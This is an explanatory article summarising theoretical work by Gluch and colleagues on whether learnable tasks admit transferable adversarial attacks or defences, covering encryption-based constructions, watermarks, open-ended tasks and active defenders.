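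Gluch and colleagues describe the result as good news in both cases, because the owner can either use a defence or stop looking for one. But the proof doesn't show which case holds for a given task. Finding the mixed strategies would mean solving a game over all circuits of a certain size, which nobody can do for photographs.

### Tasks where the answer is known

Public-key encryption gives a simple task with a transferable attack. Anyone with the public key can encrypt a message, but only someone with the secret key can decrypt it. A natural input consists of the public key, a random bit $y$ and an encryption of $y$, and its label is $y$. A classifier can label every natural input correctly by reading the unencrypted bit. For inputs in general, however, the correct label is the bit in the encrypted part.

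The attacker draws two independent bits, writes one in the open and encrypts the other. A classifier that reads the open bit is wrong half the time on these inputs. A defender that did noticeably better than guessing, or that could tell these inputs from natural ones, would break the encryption. The attack therefore reaches the maximum error rate of 50% with almost no flag gap. It works even against defenders with much more computing power than the attacker, as long as they can't break the encryption, so it doesn't need a quadratic advantage.

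Gluch and colleagues can add such a weakness to any task with two labels. They attach an encrypted zero to every natural input and reverse the correct label only if the encrypted bit is one. Natural inputs therefore keep their labels, but an attacker can attach an encrypted random bit, which makes the correct label impossible to predict. Both constructions depend on a labelling rule that can't be learned from natural data. The label of a photograph is what a person sees in it, so these tasks don't show that photographs have a transferable attack.

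Other tasks have a defence that works however much computing power the attacker has. Suppose the inputs are whole numbers, and the label is 1 at or above some unknown threshold and 0 below it. If the largest training example with label 0 is 40 and the smallest with label 1 is 43, the only doubtful inputs are 41 and 42. The defender flags doubtful inputs, and an attacker can't fool the classifier anywhere else. If, with 99% probability, every threshold that fits the training examples has at most 1% error, the defender flags at most 3% of natural inputs on average.

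### The earlier result with watermarks

The game between circuits comes from *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), which proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a defence, a transferable attack or a watermark. A watermark here lets a model's owner prove that someone has copied it. The owner prepares questions that look natural, but a party with the copied model and little computing power will answer them with more than twice the error rate allowed for the model on natural inputs. Someone who has trained a model independently, with as much computing power as the owner, can keep their errors within twice that rate.

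In their later paper, Gluch and colleagues point out that such a watermark already provides a transferable attack, because questions that defeat small defenders who have the owner's model also defeat small defenders who don't. The earlier theorem therefore implies a choice between an attack and a defence, but with much weaker guarantees. The table compares the two results at two settings.

| Result | Errors the attack causes (at least) | Flag gap under the attack (below) | Errors the defence allows (below) | Flag gap that counts as detection |
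|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 21% | 58 points | 92% | 0.05 points |
| Later | 21% | 2 points | 54% | 0.1 points |
| Earlier | 10% | 80 points | 44% | 0.0005 points |
| Later | 10% | 1 point | 25% | 0.005 points |

An attack with a flag gap of up to 58 points can't be called undetectable, and a defence that allows 92% errors is worse than guessing. Other settings don't help, because the attack's flag gap and the defence's error rate in the earlier result always add up to more than 100%. The later theorem also gives a poor defence at 21%, because its 54% error limit is above the error rate of random guessing.

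The earlier paper also describes a transferable attack in which the attacker has less computing power than the defenders. The inputs are points on a circle, and a line through the centre separates the two labels. Half of the examples are encrypted so that a computer can classify them without decrypting them. The attacker learns roughly where the line is and sends encrypted points close to it, where even a well-trained defender is most likely to be wrong. With illustrative constants, defenders with 100 times the attacker's computing power would err on about 0.1% of natural inputs but 5% of the attacker's. Without encryption, the defenders would notice that the attacker's points cluster around the line.

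Głuch and colleagues also found limits on when transferable attacks can exist. A task has a defence against all attackers if its labelling rules come from a class of bounded VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. If an attacker no larger than the defenders has a transferable attack on a task, the task also provides two distributions that differ greatly but that no small circuit can tell apart. Such pairs are a basic ingredient of cryptography, which is probably why the known examples use encryption.

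### Tasks with many right answers

The proof of the theorem relies on each input having one correct label, so if $f$ and $B^*$ disagree, at least one of them is wrong. When a system writes text or produces other open-ended output, two different answers can both be valid, and the defender may have no way to check them.

Gluch and colleagues build a task of this kind around a long computation in which each step depends on the result of the one before. Each input contains the state of the computation after $\ell$ steps and a short proof that the state is correct, where $\ell$ is called the level. A valid answer is any correct state at level $\ell+\sqrt\ell$ or higher, with its own proof. For example, an input at level 100 needs an answer at level 110 or higher. Fewer than one in a million natural inputs are above level 20, and half of all natural inputs are encrypted to hide their level.

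A model can handle natural inputs by storing a few later states during training. The attacker repeatedly feeds the model's answer back in as the next question. Even if each answer only just meets the requirement, about 2,000 rounds are enough to reach level one million. The model must eventually fail, because otherwise it and the attacker would together have completed more steps than their sizes allow. The attacker then sends an encrypted version of the question that the model failed on. Half the time, the attacker sends an unencrypted natural input instead, to match the natural mix. The model errs on about a quarter or more of these inputs, and the flags don't help because the encryption hides the high level.

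A model could still avoid the attack by answering encrypted questions better than open ones. To rule this out, the task supplies keys with some examples, and the attacker uses them to test the model on encrypted questions and read its answers.

A defender who can do more work after seeing the question wins. Starting from the state in the question, it runs the computation for another $\sqrt\ell$ steps, on the encrypted state if necessary. Gluch and colleagues call this an active adversarial defence. The defender doesn't use the published model, so it also withstands a blind attacker. The task therefore has no transferable attack, but it also has no defence with a fixed model.

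Every model does some computation after it receives an input, so the published model and the active defender differ only in how much they do. The proof limits the number of gates the published model can use per answer. In a version where the underlying computation has a hardness parameter of 0.9, a model trained with $S$ gates can use at most about $S^{0.44}$ gates per answer, while the active defender uses about $S^{0.56}$, ignoring smaller factors. Without this limit, the owner could publish the active defender's procedure as the model. The counterexample falls short of a quadratic gap because the active defender uses slightly more than $\sqrt S$ gates.

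In a similar task, the resource is training examples instead of computing steps. An active defender who collects about $\sqrt K$ new examples after seeing the input can withstand attacks that beat every fixed model trained on $K$ examples.

This advantage disappears for classification. The owner can run the active defender's procedure inside the flagging rule and flag any input where its answer differs from the published model's. The result is an ordinary defence of about the same total size. Purifiers such as DiffPure may still be useful, but the theory gives no reason to expect them to beat every fixed defence that can also flag inputs. Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others of defences that adapt to each input. None of those tested improved on fixed defences once the attacks accounted for the adaptation.

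The paper presents its result as formal support for experiments in which language models became harder to attack when given more reasoning time. The support is indirect, because the paper's active defender performs a separate computation with a proof of correctness, whereas a language model that reasons for longer is still using the same trained model.

### Applying the results to image classifiers

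These results are hard to compare with ordinary transfer attacks because they involve no perturbation budget. A perturbation of 16/255 may fool many image classifiers and still be easy to detect, in which case it isn't a transferable attack in this sense. A transferable attack might also send inputs that are unlike any particular natural photograph. Gluch and colleagues don't state a version for attackers who must start from a natural example and stay within a budget, but the classification proof seems to carry over, because a mixture of such attackers also stays within the budget and forwarding an unchanged example is still allowed.

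The sizes are asymptotic, so a tester can't use the theorem to work out how much computing power to use on images of 224 by 224 pixels. The theorem also treats each input length separately, so a task could have an attack at some lengths and a defence at others. It guarantees only that one of the two exists for at least half of all lengths, in a limiting sense.

The choice between attack and defence needs no cryptographic assumption, but the constructed tasks do. The example with two bits needs only secure public-key encryption. The task with neither an attack nor a fixed defence needs much more, including encryption that allows computation on hidden data, short proofs that can be updated after every step, and a computation that parallel processing can't speed up much.

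Two questions are still open. The first is whether every learnable task with many right answers has an attack or a defence once the larger party has a quadratic or even larger polynomial advantage. The second is whether every learnable classification task still has one or the other when the advantage is less than quadratic, which is probably the more relevant case for attackers and model owners with similar resources.
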